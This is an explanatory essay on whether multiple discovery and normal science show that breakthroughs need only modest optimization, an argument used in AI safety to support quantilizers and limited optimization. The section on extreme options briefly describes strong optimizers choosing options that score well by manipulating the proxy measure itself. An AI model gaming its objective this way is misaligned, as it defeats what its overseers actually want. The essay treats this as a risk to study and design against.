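# Multiple discovery and incremental science as evidence that breakthroughs come by ordinary steps

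## The argument and the ideas it uses

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, working separately, each filed papers for a telephone at the United States patent office. Bell got the patent. In *Two Paths to the Telephone*, the historian Hounshell (1981) calls the episode an instructive example of simultaneous invention.

A multiple is a discovery that two or more people or teams make independently. A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or team ever made. Both terms come from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. "Discovery" here includes inventions, theories and proofs as well as new findings. The usual examples of multiples are the telephone, the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and Darwin and Wallace's theory of natural selection. Popular accounts sometimes stretch the idea. Indiana Public Media (2021), for instance, defines multiple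 discovery as the hypothesis that most scientific breakthroughs happen this way, which is a much stronger claim than that some do.

Many people have taken these cases as evidence about how hard breakthroughs are. In AI safety that inference supports an argument about how powerful an AI system has to be before it can do important work:

1. Many major discoveries were multiples.
2. Each of them therefore lay within reach of several people once the necessary earlier work existed.
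3. Those people were competent, and not extreme.
4. So important work can proceed by steps that each need only a little optimization, meaning only a little selection of the best option from many.

No single author seems to have made the whole argument. Anthropologists and sociologists supplied the first two steps between 1917 and 1963, while arguing about culture and genius. The interest in limited optimization comes from AI safety researchers of the 2010s, who drew on decision theory rather than the history of science. The third step has the least support among earlier writers, since the two best-known defenders of inevitable discovery did not believe it.

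### Why extreme options are risky

The argument addresses a worry about machines that search very hard for the best option. People can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they give the machine a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy stops tracking the goal when someone optimises for it hard enough. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, illustrates the law with a basketball team that drafts its players on height alone.

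Taller players tend to be better, so a coach who prefers taller applicants will get a better team than one who picks at random. The players will still disappoint anyone who expected their skill to match their height, because the correlation is imperfect and choosing by height also selects for the part of height unrelated to skill. This problem is fairly mild, and a coach who knows the size of the error can allow for it. The rule fails more seriously at extreme heights. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Nobody like Wadlow is among the ordinary applicants, so a coach could use height successfully for years and then find that the rule fails completely when the search widens to the whole world.

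*Embedded Agency* calls this second kind of failure extremal Goodhart. People learn that a proxy works by watching ordinary cases, so nobody has checked whether it works for extreme options. A large enough space of options also contains some that score well by manipulating the measure itself. These failures tend to appear only as optimization grows stronger, so good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence that a strong one will behave well.

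Far-tail optimization means picking options so rare that an unselective process would almost never produce them. If transformative work requires it, developers must choose between a system too weak to matter and one strong enough to pick the equivalent of Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, who would have been a poor choice for a basketball team because he needed leg braces to walk. The history of multiple discovery seems to offer a way out. If several competent people could each reach the calculus from the mathematics of their day, perhaps none of them needed far-tail optimization to do it.

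### Measuring optimization in bits

Calling an option extreme only makes sense against a background. That background is the base distribution: the range of options, with their probabilities, that an unselective process such as ordinary human work would produce. Optimization strength is the rarity of the chosen option within it. If *p* is the chance that a single random draw would score at least as well as the chosen option, then

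bits of selection = log₂(1/*p*).

Suppose a laboratory wants a plan for an experiment, and the base distribution is the set of plans that trained researchers in the field would write. A plan that only one researcher in eight would match takes 3 bits, one that one in 1,024 would match takes 10, and a one-in-a-million plan takes about 20. Each further bit halves the share of plans that do as well. A manager who could only collect drafts and keep the top scorer would need roughly a thousand drafts to reach 10 bits and a million to reach 20. Because plans are scored by the proxy, bits measure how strongly a plan was selected, not whether it is good.

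The same formula applies to people, but there the third premise is ambiguous. The same person might be one in a million in the general population, which is 20 bits, and one in a hundred among trained specialists in the right field, which is under 7. Whether the discoverer was "not extreme" therefore depends on the reference class, the group they are compared with.

Much of the case for choosing specialists as the reference class rests on what Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, called normal science, research that solves puzzles within an accepted framework. A specialist inherits the framework's problems, instruments and standards, and so starts from a much better base distribution than a clever outsider. If breakthroughs grow out of normal science, they may be rare mostly because few people have that inheritance, and only a little because the last step is unlikely.

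### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor turned the idea of limited optimization into a specific procedure, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor was a research fellow, describes how it works. The designer picks a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take each. The system ranks the actions by expected utility, which serves as the proxy, discards everything below the top fraction *q*, and chooses at random from what remains.

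In *When to use quantilization*, an action *a* with probability *p*(*a*) in the base distribution gets probability *p*(*a*)/*q* if it lies in the top fraction *q*, and zero otherwise. With *q* = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks, it comes to resemble a maximizer, which always takes the top-scoring action. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 applies at least log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits of selection.

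Dividing by *q* provides the protection, because no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. This also caps the expected harm. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by increasing some other fatal disease. A maximizer would do this if it scored highest. If humans would do it once in a billion times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do it at most once in ten million, however well it scores. The designer does not need to foresee or forbid the strategy. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, while the hardest possible search might have ended up choosing only among bad apples.

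The drawback is that the cap applies equally to brilliant actions. If only one human research plan in a billion would solve some important problem, the same quantilizer finds such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. Its designer can shrink *q* until success becomes likely, but by then *q* is close to one in a billion, the system is applying about 30 bits of optimization, and little of the protection remains. MIRI concedes that agents of this sort are less likely to find extraordinary strategies, "thereby reducing both the benefits and the risks". *Embedded Agency* focuses more on the temptation to keep shrinking *q*, which seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. It is also unclear where a trustworthy base distribution would come from.

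The seriousness of the objection depends on how people do good work. A quantilizer is hopeless at a problem that requires a single one-in-a-billion leap, but it might do well at one that can be solved by ten successive choices, each of which one specialist in eight would make. The record of multiple discoveries matters to AI safety because it appears to show that great discoveries solved problems of the second kind.

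### How discovery came to look inevitable

The modern form of the thesis begins with *The Superorganic*, by the American anthropologist Kroeber (1917). Kroeber was attacking the eugenics movement and the habit of explaining civilizations by heredity, and he used multiple discoveries as evidence. He argued that if two people of different make-up arrive at the same invention, its content must come from the civilization they share. He called the history of inventions "one endless chain of parallel instances" and cited oxygen, Neptune, the steamboat, photography and anaesthetics, among other examples. He was also sure that if Wallace had died at sea and Darwin had fallen fatally ill before publishing, others close behind would have proposed natural selection almost at once.

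It was easy to be that certain, because nobody can run the experiment. People still use the thought experiment, and *Progression of the Inevitable* proposes Jean-Baptiste Lamarck as a possible replacement for Darwin and Wallace. Lamarck died in 1829, almost thirty years before they published, and Kroeber had named him as someone who did not come up with the idea.

Kroeber described discoverers as "unusually able men" with superior faculties from birth. He argued that every large population produces such people at a steady rate, so a civilization that is ready for a discovery will have some on hand. A discovery can therefore be inevitable and still be difficult. A country of 50 million people contains about fifty with one-in-a-million ability, and if two of them reach the same idea in the same year, the idea may still have required talent that rare, or about 20 bits. Readers have sometimes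 taken more from Kroeber's essay than it says. Alex Golub, who edited a 2013 abridgement, summarizes it as claiming that anyone of above-average intelligence may be able to make an invention once the culture is ready.

In a reply published the same year, *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*, fellow anthropologist Edward Sapir found another gap in the argument. He accepted that the growth of knowledge has a certain inevitability, but attributed much of it to the fixed nature of the objective world, where Kroeber saw a social force. One of Kroeber's own examples illustrates this. Two expeditions reached the South Pole in one summer. They arrived at the same place because there is only one South Pole, and the coincidence doesn't show how hard the journey was.

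In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas replaced Kroeber's examples with a list of 148 cases. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. They also held that nobody can know in advance what will be invented. This counts somewhat against the idea that the steps are easy, because a step can look small afterwards even if it was hard to pick out from the other small steps available at the time.

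Merton went furthest, proposing in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. He thought the singletons needed explaining. The historian Brooke reports one of Merton's better arguments for this, that scientists worry so much about priority because they know rivals are close. On this view, a singleton is a discovery that others would have made if someone hadn't published it first. The proposal is hard to refute because one can always suppose that an unknown rival was close to making the same discovery.

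Merton was more careful about what multiple discoveries imply. According to Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, the subtitle of a 1961 magazine article by Merton said that "lesser men" had duplicated great scientists' discoveries, leading some to call genius superfluous, and then promised a broader view. Merton (1963) set out that view in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*: a scientific genius does alone what would otherwise take "a considerable array" of other scientists of varying talent. As partial evidence, Merton cited the many multiple discoveries in which undoubted geniuses took part. This view is close to the opposite of the third premise, because it allows that lesser scientists could have done the work, but only in large numbers and perhaps only after some delay.

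In the same paper, Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that are "still poorly identified". This may be the strongest objection to inferring that a discovery was easy because it was made more than once. Historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem and failed. A list of multiples records two successes in three attempts the same way as two in three thousand, though the second case took far more selection. Merton therefore warned that if a funding agency cuts "wasteful duplication" down to one grant per problem, the discovery may no longer be inevitable.

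The thesis is still in use. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), an analysis of more than 40 million journal articles, finds, as Merton did, that breakthroughs emerge as multiples and owe more to historical context than to individual genius. But a larger count mainly tests the first premise, that many major discoveries were multiples. Testing the second, that they were within reach of several people once the earlier work existed, requires evidence about failed attempts and about how long a discovery would have waited without its discoverer. Testing the third, that the discoverers were not extreme, requires comparing them with a stated reference class. The conclusion also relies on an assumption missing from the numbered steps, that many small selections stay weak when combined. However, ten independent one-in-eight choices in a row make a sequence that chance would produce about once in a billion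 tries.

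## How normal science accumulates, and who does the work

The second step of the argument is that a discovery comes within reach of several people once the necessary earlier work exists. That work might leave a next step that any trained researcher could take, or it might only expose a problem that very few people can solve. Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the 1962 book that made the term "normal science" famous, argued that both happen, at different stages in a field's development.

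### How a framework supplies puzzles

Kuhn called an accepted framework a paradigm. It begins as a concrete achievement, such as Newton's mechanics or Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry, that other researchers take as a model. At first it solves only a few problems well. Kuhn compared it to a judge's decision in common law, which later courts have to interpret for new and harder cases. Most scientists spend their whole careers extending a paradigm to new and harder problems, which Kuhn called mopping up.

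Some scientists doing normal science measure the facts that the paradigm marks as important. Others compare its predictions with observation, or fill in what the theory left open. Newton's law of gravitation contains a constant that sets the strength of the force, but Newton could solve his own problems without knowing its value. According to Kuhn, nobody built an apparatus that could measure it until a century after Newton's *Principia*. The theory gave experimenters a reason to measure the constant and some assurance that it had a stable value.

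Kuhn likened these problems to jigsaw puzzles. Solvers can assume that a solution exists, and rules limit what counts as one. Kuhn doubted that finding a cure for cancer was a puzzle, since it might have no solution. A child who scatters the pieces might make a more original picture than the one on the box, but hasn't solved the puzzle. Scientists may keep the rules through long periods of failure. Eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances. Scientists kept the law, and in 1750 one of them found how to make the derivation work.

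Puzzles are the most favourable case for the argument that breakthroughs come by ordinary steps. Researchers have much less searching to do when they know that an answer exists, roughly what it will look like and how to check it. Before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured electrical attraction, other experimenters had tried with ordinary pan balances and found no regularity. Coulomb built special apparatus to measure the force between point charges, because theory by then implied that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. The result surprised nobody, and several of his contemporaries had predicted it.

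A puzzle in normal science can be very hard even when everyone expects the answer. Kuhn wrote that building the instruments of normal science has demanded first-rate talent, and that many of the greatest scientists worked on nothing but puzzles. So a discovery may come out of normal science and still be beyond the ability of an ordinary scientist.

### How puzzles expose anomalies

Normal scientists don't look for surprises, but Kuhn thought they find them anyway, because detailed expectations let them notice when something has gone wrong. He called these failures of expectation anomalies. To illustrate how people respond to them, he described an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, very briefly at first and then for gradually longer periods. Some cards were impossible, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people nearly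 always named these as ordinary cards without hesitating. With longer exposures they grew uneasy, and most eventually saw what was wrong, sometimes suddenly. Even at forty times the exposure that ordinary cards required, people misidentified more than 10% of the anomalous ones.

Wilhelm Roentgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895 followed a similar course. Roentgen was studying cathode rays when he noticed a screen glowing some distance from his shielded apparatus, and he spent seven weeks establishing the cause. Many European laboratories had similar equipment, so other physicists must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. At least one had seen the same glow but discovered nothing, and William Crookes had noticed that his photographic plates were fogged for no apparent reason. Lists of multiples usually leave out near misses like these. Roentgen differed from the others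 in following up the evidence until he could explain it.

Shared training also gives researchers the same blind spots. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested the gas now called oxygen by mixing two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, the standard check on air quality. Ordinary air left a residue of about one volume, and chemists expected any other gas to leave more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both men took it for a form of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost no residue.

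Kroeber listed oxygen among his parallel discoveries, but on Kuhn's account the chemists involved did not all discover the same thing. Carl Scheele prepared the gas first but published too late to have any influence. Priestley collected it in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then believed burning bodies gave off. By 1777 Lavoisier, perhaps helped by hints from Priestley, had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. Priestley never accepted this. Several chemists could collect oxygen, but chemistry changed because Lavoisier understood what it was, and Priestley could not have done that in his place. Kuhn thought Lavoisier was helped by his conviction, held since 1772, that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory.

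Kuhn connected normal science with multiples, and had studied one of them, the conservation of energy, in detail. He took the emergence of a novelty from several laboratories at once as a sign of how traditional normal science is and how completely it prepares the way for its own overthrow. This partly supports the second step of the argument. People with the same training and instruments will tend to run into the same anomalies at about the same time, so several of them will be in a position to make the discovery. But the X-ray case suggests that the fraction who succeed can be small.

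### What a revolution adds

Some anomalies resist every attempt to resolve them, and the field enters a crisis. Astronomers using Ptolemy's earth-centred system could correct any particular error by adjusting its circles, but the correction tended to produce an error elsewhere. Over the centuries the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy. By the early 1770s, there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists working on gases. Researchers in a crisis become willing to try anything and start to argue about fundamentals. Eventually somebody proposes a new paradigm, and if the field accepts it, normal science resumes on that basis.

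Kuhn called this change a revolution and held that, unlike normal research, it is not cumulative. A theory that resolves an anomaly must somewhere make a different prediction from its predecessor, so they cannot both be right and one must displace the other. One objection is that Newton's mechanics still holds within Einstein's as a good approximation at low speeds. Kuhn replied that any theory will look unrefuted if its defenders restrict it to the cases where it already worked. Phlogiston theory would survive on those terms too, since it explained why bodies burn and why metals have more in common than their ores do.

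This doesn't fully answer the objection, because engineers still rely on Newton's mechanics, while nobody relies on phlogiston theory. Kuhn accepted that part of what a paradigm achieves always proves permanent, so results can accumulate across a revolution even if theories do not. But the argument about discovery depends on whether researchers could have reached the new framework by taking more steps of the same kind, and Kuhn thought they could not. Centuries of competent adjustments to Ptolemy's circles never produced Copernicus's system, although they convinced some of Europe's best astronomers that something was wrong.

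Kuhn therefore supports only half of the argument, because he explains how ordinary work prepares a breakthrough but not how anyone makes it. He wrote that a new paradigm may come all at once, sometimes in the middle of the night, to someone immersed in the crisis, and that the process might remain permanently inscrutable. He also thought that the people responsible are almost always very young or new to the field, because they are less committed to the old rules, though he admitted that the claim badly needed systematic study. If he was right, innovators may be unusual mainly in their position, which would make them much less rare than geniuses. But every field has plenty of newcomers, and most never start a revolution.

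In normal science, the paradigm sets the standards for judging a solution. In a revolution, each side argues from its own paradigm, and Kuhn saw no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* notes his claim that science under different paradigms is "incommensurable", meaning roughly that they lack a common measure. A procedure that ranks ideas by a fixed score from the old paradigm could therefore do well on the puzzles of normal science and still put a revolutionary idea near the bottom.

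Much important work needs no revolution, however. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, an essay on the distribution of scientific talent, suggests that biology has fewer strong assumptions to overthrow than physics. It describes the history of the gene-editing tool CRISPR in four steps, in which researchers noticed suspicious repeated sequences in certain bacteria, worked out what they were for, turned them into an editing tool, and then improved the tool. None of these steps was a paradigm shift, yet CRISPR has been enormously useful. If most transformative work is like this, Kuhn's point about revolutions only slightly weakens the argument that breakthroughs come by ordinary steps.

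### Invention as recombination

The last two CRISPR steps are closer to invention than to science. There is a long tradition of treating invention as recombination, in which inventors mostly put existing parts together in new ways. The incandescent light bulb, for instance, combines electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb.

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, tried to measure how much of invention fits this description, using United States patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label what is new in each patent with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. Whenever the patent office adds a code, it reclassifies older patents that fit it, so the codes keep a consistent meaning across two centuries.

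Youn and colleagues treated each code as a part and the set of codes on a patent as a combination. Suppose one patent carries codes A and B. A later patent with the same codes adds neither a new part nor a new combination. If the next patent carries A and C, and no earlier patent carried C, it adds both a new part and a new combination.

Youn and colleagues found that 77% of patents carry at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half carried only one, but by the end of the period that share had fallen to about 12%. Until about 1870 the numbers of patents, codes and combinations all grew together. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly, while new combinations kept pace with patents. Over the whole period, about 60 of every 100 patents introduced a new combination. The other 40 reused an existing one, which Youn and colleagues interpret as refinement of existing inventions.

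So most inventors since the late nineteenth century have worked with parts that were already available to everyone else, which helps explain why two of them might arrive at the same device. The device is still hard to find, because there are so many possible combinations. With 161,000 codes there are about 13 billion pairs and about 700 trillion sets of three, while the United States had granted fewer than 10 million patents by 2010. Most combinations are useless, and Youn and colleagues give the example of an espresso-making toothbrush. Picking out one particular set of three from all the others would take about 49 bits of selection. Inventors do far better than random because they know a great deal about which parts might work together, but the patent record doesn't show how much of that knowledge is common to the whole trade and how much belongs to a few people.

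The codes have other limits as evidence about breakthroughs. They describe only the parts of a patent that an examiner considers new. Reclassifying older patents may also make recent decades seem to have introduced fewer new parts than they did, since a code created today can take its date from a much older patent. Each patent also counts once, so a patent on the transistor has the same weight as one on a slightly better hinge.

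### Whether minor contributors carry science

Two competing hypotheses describe who does the work that matters, and neither Kuhn's account nor the patent counts settle which is right. The Ortega hypothesis, named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, is that great advances depend on a mass of small contributions by unremarkable researchers. The Newton hypothesis, named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, is that leading scientists build mainly on the work of other leading scientists.

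The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea in 1972. According to Nintil, they took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and checked whose work those papers cited. Physicists at nine top departments made up 21% of the profession and received 60% of the citations. The 26% of physicists with at least one honorific award received 70%, and the 8% who were very highly cited received 43%. In a second sample, from *Physical Review*, even papers of little influence disproportionately cited the work of eminent physicists. The Coles tentatively concluded that the number of scientists could fall without slowing the advance of science.

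Lutz Bornmann, Félix de Moya Anegón and Loet Leydesdorff repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010). They used all articles and conference papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences, and the papers they cited. If the Ortega hypothesis were right, highly cited and moderately cited papers would cite work of moderate impact equally often. But in every field, highly cited papers cited earlier highly cited work more often than moderately cited papers did, which favours the Newton hypothesis.

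These results count against the view that all scientists contribute about equally. They are much weaker evidence that progress depends on extreme people, because the elite in the Coles' study is rather large. Being in the top 26% of physicists takes about 2 bits of selection, and being in the top 8% takes less than 4. Physicists are already a selected group, but a defender of the argument's third step could accept the Coles' figures in full and still say that a physicist in the top twelfth is competent rather than extreme.

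Other counts show a steeper concentration. Nintil cites work by John Ioannidis and colleagues (2014), who found that about 15 million scientists published something between 1996 and 2011, but only 1% published every year. That 1% appear as authors on 40% of all the papers and 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. Some of this must reflect the habit of listing the head of a laboratory on every paper it produces. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley found a similar pattern at the Los Alamos and Brookhaven laboratories, where most researchers published very little and a few published a great deal. He proposed that producing a paper takes several abilities whose effects multiply. Someone 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such abilities would then produce about 25 times as much, without needing to be exceptional at any one of them.

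All of this relies on citations and authorship, and fame distorts both. *The Matthew Effect in Science*, a 1968 paper Merton based partly on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, describes how well-known scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. He named the effect after the verse in St Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who already have. It occurs in joint papers and in multiple discoveries, where the more famous discoverer tends to get the recognition. One laureate told Zuckerman about a scientist who had an idea for an experiment and asked one person after another, but found no one willing to try it. The laureate said the man became "a footnote" after others did the experiment and won the Nobel Prize.

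The Coles had considered this problem, and compared physicists who had won the Nobel Prize in the five years up to 1961 with those who would win it in the following few years. In 1961 the future winners were cited more, 62 times on average against 42, so the prize itself didn't explain their citations. But physicists can be famous well before they win a Nobel, and the comparison doesn't rule out fame as the cause. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts argued that reference lists leave out much of what a paper relies on. Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin suggested that differences in talent might be real but small, with luck and the Matthew effect producing most of the gap in citations. Nintil finds this implausible given the research on intelligence and creativity, but grants that the larger study by Bornmann and colleagues doesn't answer this objection, because that study uses the same kind of data.

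The most important issue is probably whether someone else could have done the same work. The Coles found that 15 to 20% of the work cited in important papers came from scientists outside the elite, but they argued that many other people could have done that work, whereas a physicist like Murray Gell-Mann would be hard to replace. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on an assumption about what would have happened without particular scientists, which citation counts cannot test.

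One of the Coles later changed his mind about the policy conclusion. Cole and Meyer (1985) followed physicists hired as assistant professors in the United States between 1963 and 1975. Of those hired between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations over eleven years. But the share of new physicists who went on to do cited work hardly changed as hiring rose and then fell. If universities had hired the best people first and then weaker ones, the share should have dropped in the years of heavy hiring. Cole and Meyer concluded that scientific advance does depend on the number of people who enter science. Nintil points out that most of the extra physicists may still have contributed little, and that the result might only show that universities could not tell in advance who would be good. That would still be a reason to hire more people, at least until someone finds a way to predict who will be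 good.

### Genius as a substitute for numbers

Merton's view that one genius is the equivalent of many lesser scientists offers a way to reconcile the two hypotheses. His main example was the physicist Lord Kelvin. Merton reported that an examination of some 400 of Kelvin's 661 scientific communications and addresses turned up at least 32 discoveries that, by Kelvin's own testimony, other people had made independently. These involved 30 other scientists, some of them geniuses in their own right, like George Stokes and Hermann von Helmholtz, and others talented people of lower rank.

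Merton took this to show that Kelvin was worth many other scientists. But 30 rivals across 32 discoveries is only about one rival for each. Although it would have taken many people to replace Kelvin's whole record, replacing any one of these discoveries took perhaps one other person, who in some cases was merely talented. The figures are therefore better evidence that Kelvin was extraordinarily productive than that each discovery was extraordinarily hard. To that extent, they support the third step of the argument more than Merton's formula suggests.

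The sample is biased, though. It includes only discoveries for which Kelvin knew of a rival, so it cannot show how many of his other results nobody else would have found. It also leaves out people who worked on the same 32 problems without success, so the rivals who matched Kelvin may have been the few successes among many attempts.

### What happens when leading scientists disappear

Economists have tried to test more directly how replaceable prominent scientists are by studying events that removed them for reasons unrelated to the state of their research. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the premature deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. After a death, the quality-adjusted output of the scientist's co-authors fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

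*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, found a quite different effect on the star's field. The researchers looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared the small subfields in which each had worked with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After the death, former collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of these people were new to the subfield and drew on different earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure who is still active.

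This fits Kuhn's remark about newcomers fairly well, and it suggests that some scientists who seem irreplaceable are partly holding others back. It is less informative about breakthroughs, because by the time these scientists died they had already made the discoveries that brought them eminence, and everybody else could build on them. The study shows that a subfield can do without its star afterwards, but not whether it could have begun without that star. The outsiders who moved in may also have been exceptional, since a vacancy at the top of a promising field is likely to attract strong candidates.

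The Nazi government created a harsher version of the same experiment when it dismissed Jewish and politically suspect scientists from German universities after 1933. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), the economist Fabian Waldinger examined the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, and found no sign that they became less productive when their department lost colleagues, even very distinguished ones. But in *Quality Matters* (2010), he reported that doctoral students in mathematics departments that lost their best professors had worse careers, both soon afterwards and in the long run.

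The dismissals also harmed whole departments. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared their effect with that of the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than other dismissals, which Waldinger attributes to the stars' importance in attracting other good scientists.

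However, a department's losses are a poor measure of the losses to science as a whole. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and kept working, so the world still got the discoveries that Göttingen or Berlin lost. Waldinger's results do indicate that star scientists matter a good deal through the students they train and the people they attract. An account of discovery that counts only who took the final step would miss this influence.

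### Whether extra ability still matters at the top

A defender of the third step might say that a researcher only has to be good enough to understand the field, and that beyond this threshold luck and position decide who makes the discovery. *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), by Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, tested something close to this using the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students in which each country enters a team of up to six. The paper traced the later careers of 4,711 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Nearly all of them would have had extreme mathematical ability by the standards of the general population.

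Even within this group, scores at about age 18 predicted later research. Each additional point, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. At that rate, a ten-point difference would mean about 55% more citations. Gold medallists were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics programmes. The medals themselves do not appear to have caused the later success, since students who just reached the score for a better medal did no better later than those who just missed it.

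That is hard to reconcile with a threshold, at least in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same scores. So a good deal of very rare ability goes unused, and a person needs access to a research community as well as talent. However, the contest sets problems that are known to have solutions and gives contestants a few hours to solve them, so it measures skill at puzzles in almost exactly Kuhn's sense. Scores may be less useful for predicting who would do well in a crisis.

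### Improvement without understanding

The studies of stars and medallists all concern individual ability. A group may also improve something over time even if none of its members understands it well. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). They gave volunteers a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, and asked them to place the weights so that the wheel would roll down an inclined track as fast as possible.

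The wheel's speed depends on two physical effects. Moving the weights towards the hub makes the wheel easier to spin, and placing them unevenly can give it a better start by shifting its centre of mass. The experimenters ran 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and the experimenters then passed that person's last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next person in the chain.

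The wheels became considerably faster along the chains. To test whether understanding had also improved, the experimenters showed people pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. The last people in the chains did hardly better than the first. They had inherited a good wheel and made small changes to it, keeping the ones that worked.

In a second set of 14 chains, people could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked for the next person to read. This did not produce faster wheels or better overall understanding. Many people passed on a theory that covered only one of the two effects, and those who received it tended to focus on that effect and neglect the other. Something similar happened on a larger scale with Priestley and Lavoisier's test for air, where an inherited procedure steered both chemists away from identifying the gas they had.

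This experiment gives the clearest support here for the idea that modest steps can add up to something no participant could have designed. But the conditions were favorable, because the experimenters timed every attempt, so each person could see at once whether a change had helped and discard it if it hadn't. A search by small steps depends heavily on that kind of feedback, and scientists don't always have it. According to Kuhn, Copernicus's system predicted the positions of the planets no better than Ptolemy's, so an astronomer who judged the two by accuracy alone would have had no reason to switch.

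## Four discoveries that several people made

The size of the last step to a discovery depends on what people already had when somebody took it. Historians have studied the calculus, natural selection, the telephone and the conservation of energy closely enough to say roughly what was available beforehand, who else had it, and what the discoverers added.

### Calculus

Calculus connects two problems that look unrelated. One is to find the tangent to a curve at a point, which shows how steep the curve is there. The other is to find the area under the curve. By 1660 mathematicians could solve both for many curves.

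In 1635 the Italian Bonaventura Cavalieri published a method for finding areas that treated a figure as a stack of infinitely many parallel lines. By 1647 he had used it to show that the area under *y* = *x*ⁿ from 0 to *a* is *a*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1), for every whole *n* up to 9. Pierre de Fermat, a lawyer in Toulouse, was circulating a method for tangents by about 1637. For *y* = *x*², in modern notation, the method is roughly to compare the curve's height at *x* with its height at a nearby point *x* + *e*. The difference is 2*xe* + *e*². Dividing by *e* gives 2*x* + *e*, and dropping the leftover *e* gives the steepness, 2*x*. René Descartes showed in 1637 how to describe curves by equations, and in 1656 John Wallis extended the area rule to fractional powers.

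Finding tangents and finding areas are inverse problems. The area under *x*² is *x*³/3, and the steepness of *x*³/3 is *x*², so anyone who can find tangents can find areas by working backwards. The Scottish mathematician James Gregory published a geometrical proof of this relation in 1668, and Isaac Barrow, Newton's predecessor as professor at Cambridge, published another in 1670. Both proofs appeared before Newton or Leibniz published anything about calculus.

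Newton was the first to turn the relation into a general method that worked on almost any curve without needing a new trick for each one. He did this between 1664 and 1666, in his early twenties, soon after teaching himself mathematics from Descartes and Wallis. He extended Wallis's work to write difficult expressions as infinite sums of powers of *x*, which let him find the area one term at a time. He thought of a curve as the path of a moving point and of its steepness as a ratio of two speeds, which he called fluxions. He showed a paper on his method to a few people in 1669 but published no full account until 1704.

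Leibniz was a German lawyer and diplomat who knew little advanced mathematics when he arrived in Paris in 1672. There the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens asked him to add up the series 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 and so on. Leibniz noticed that each term is a difference between two simpler fractions (for instance, 1/3 = 2/2 − 2/3), so nearly everything cancels and the total is 2. He applied the same idea to curves, treating an area as a sum of infinitely many thin strips and a tangent as a ratio of infinitely small differences, so that summing and differencing undo each other as they do with numbers. He introduced the symbols ∫ and *d* in the autumn of 1675 and published his rules for tangents in 1684 and for areas in 1686.

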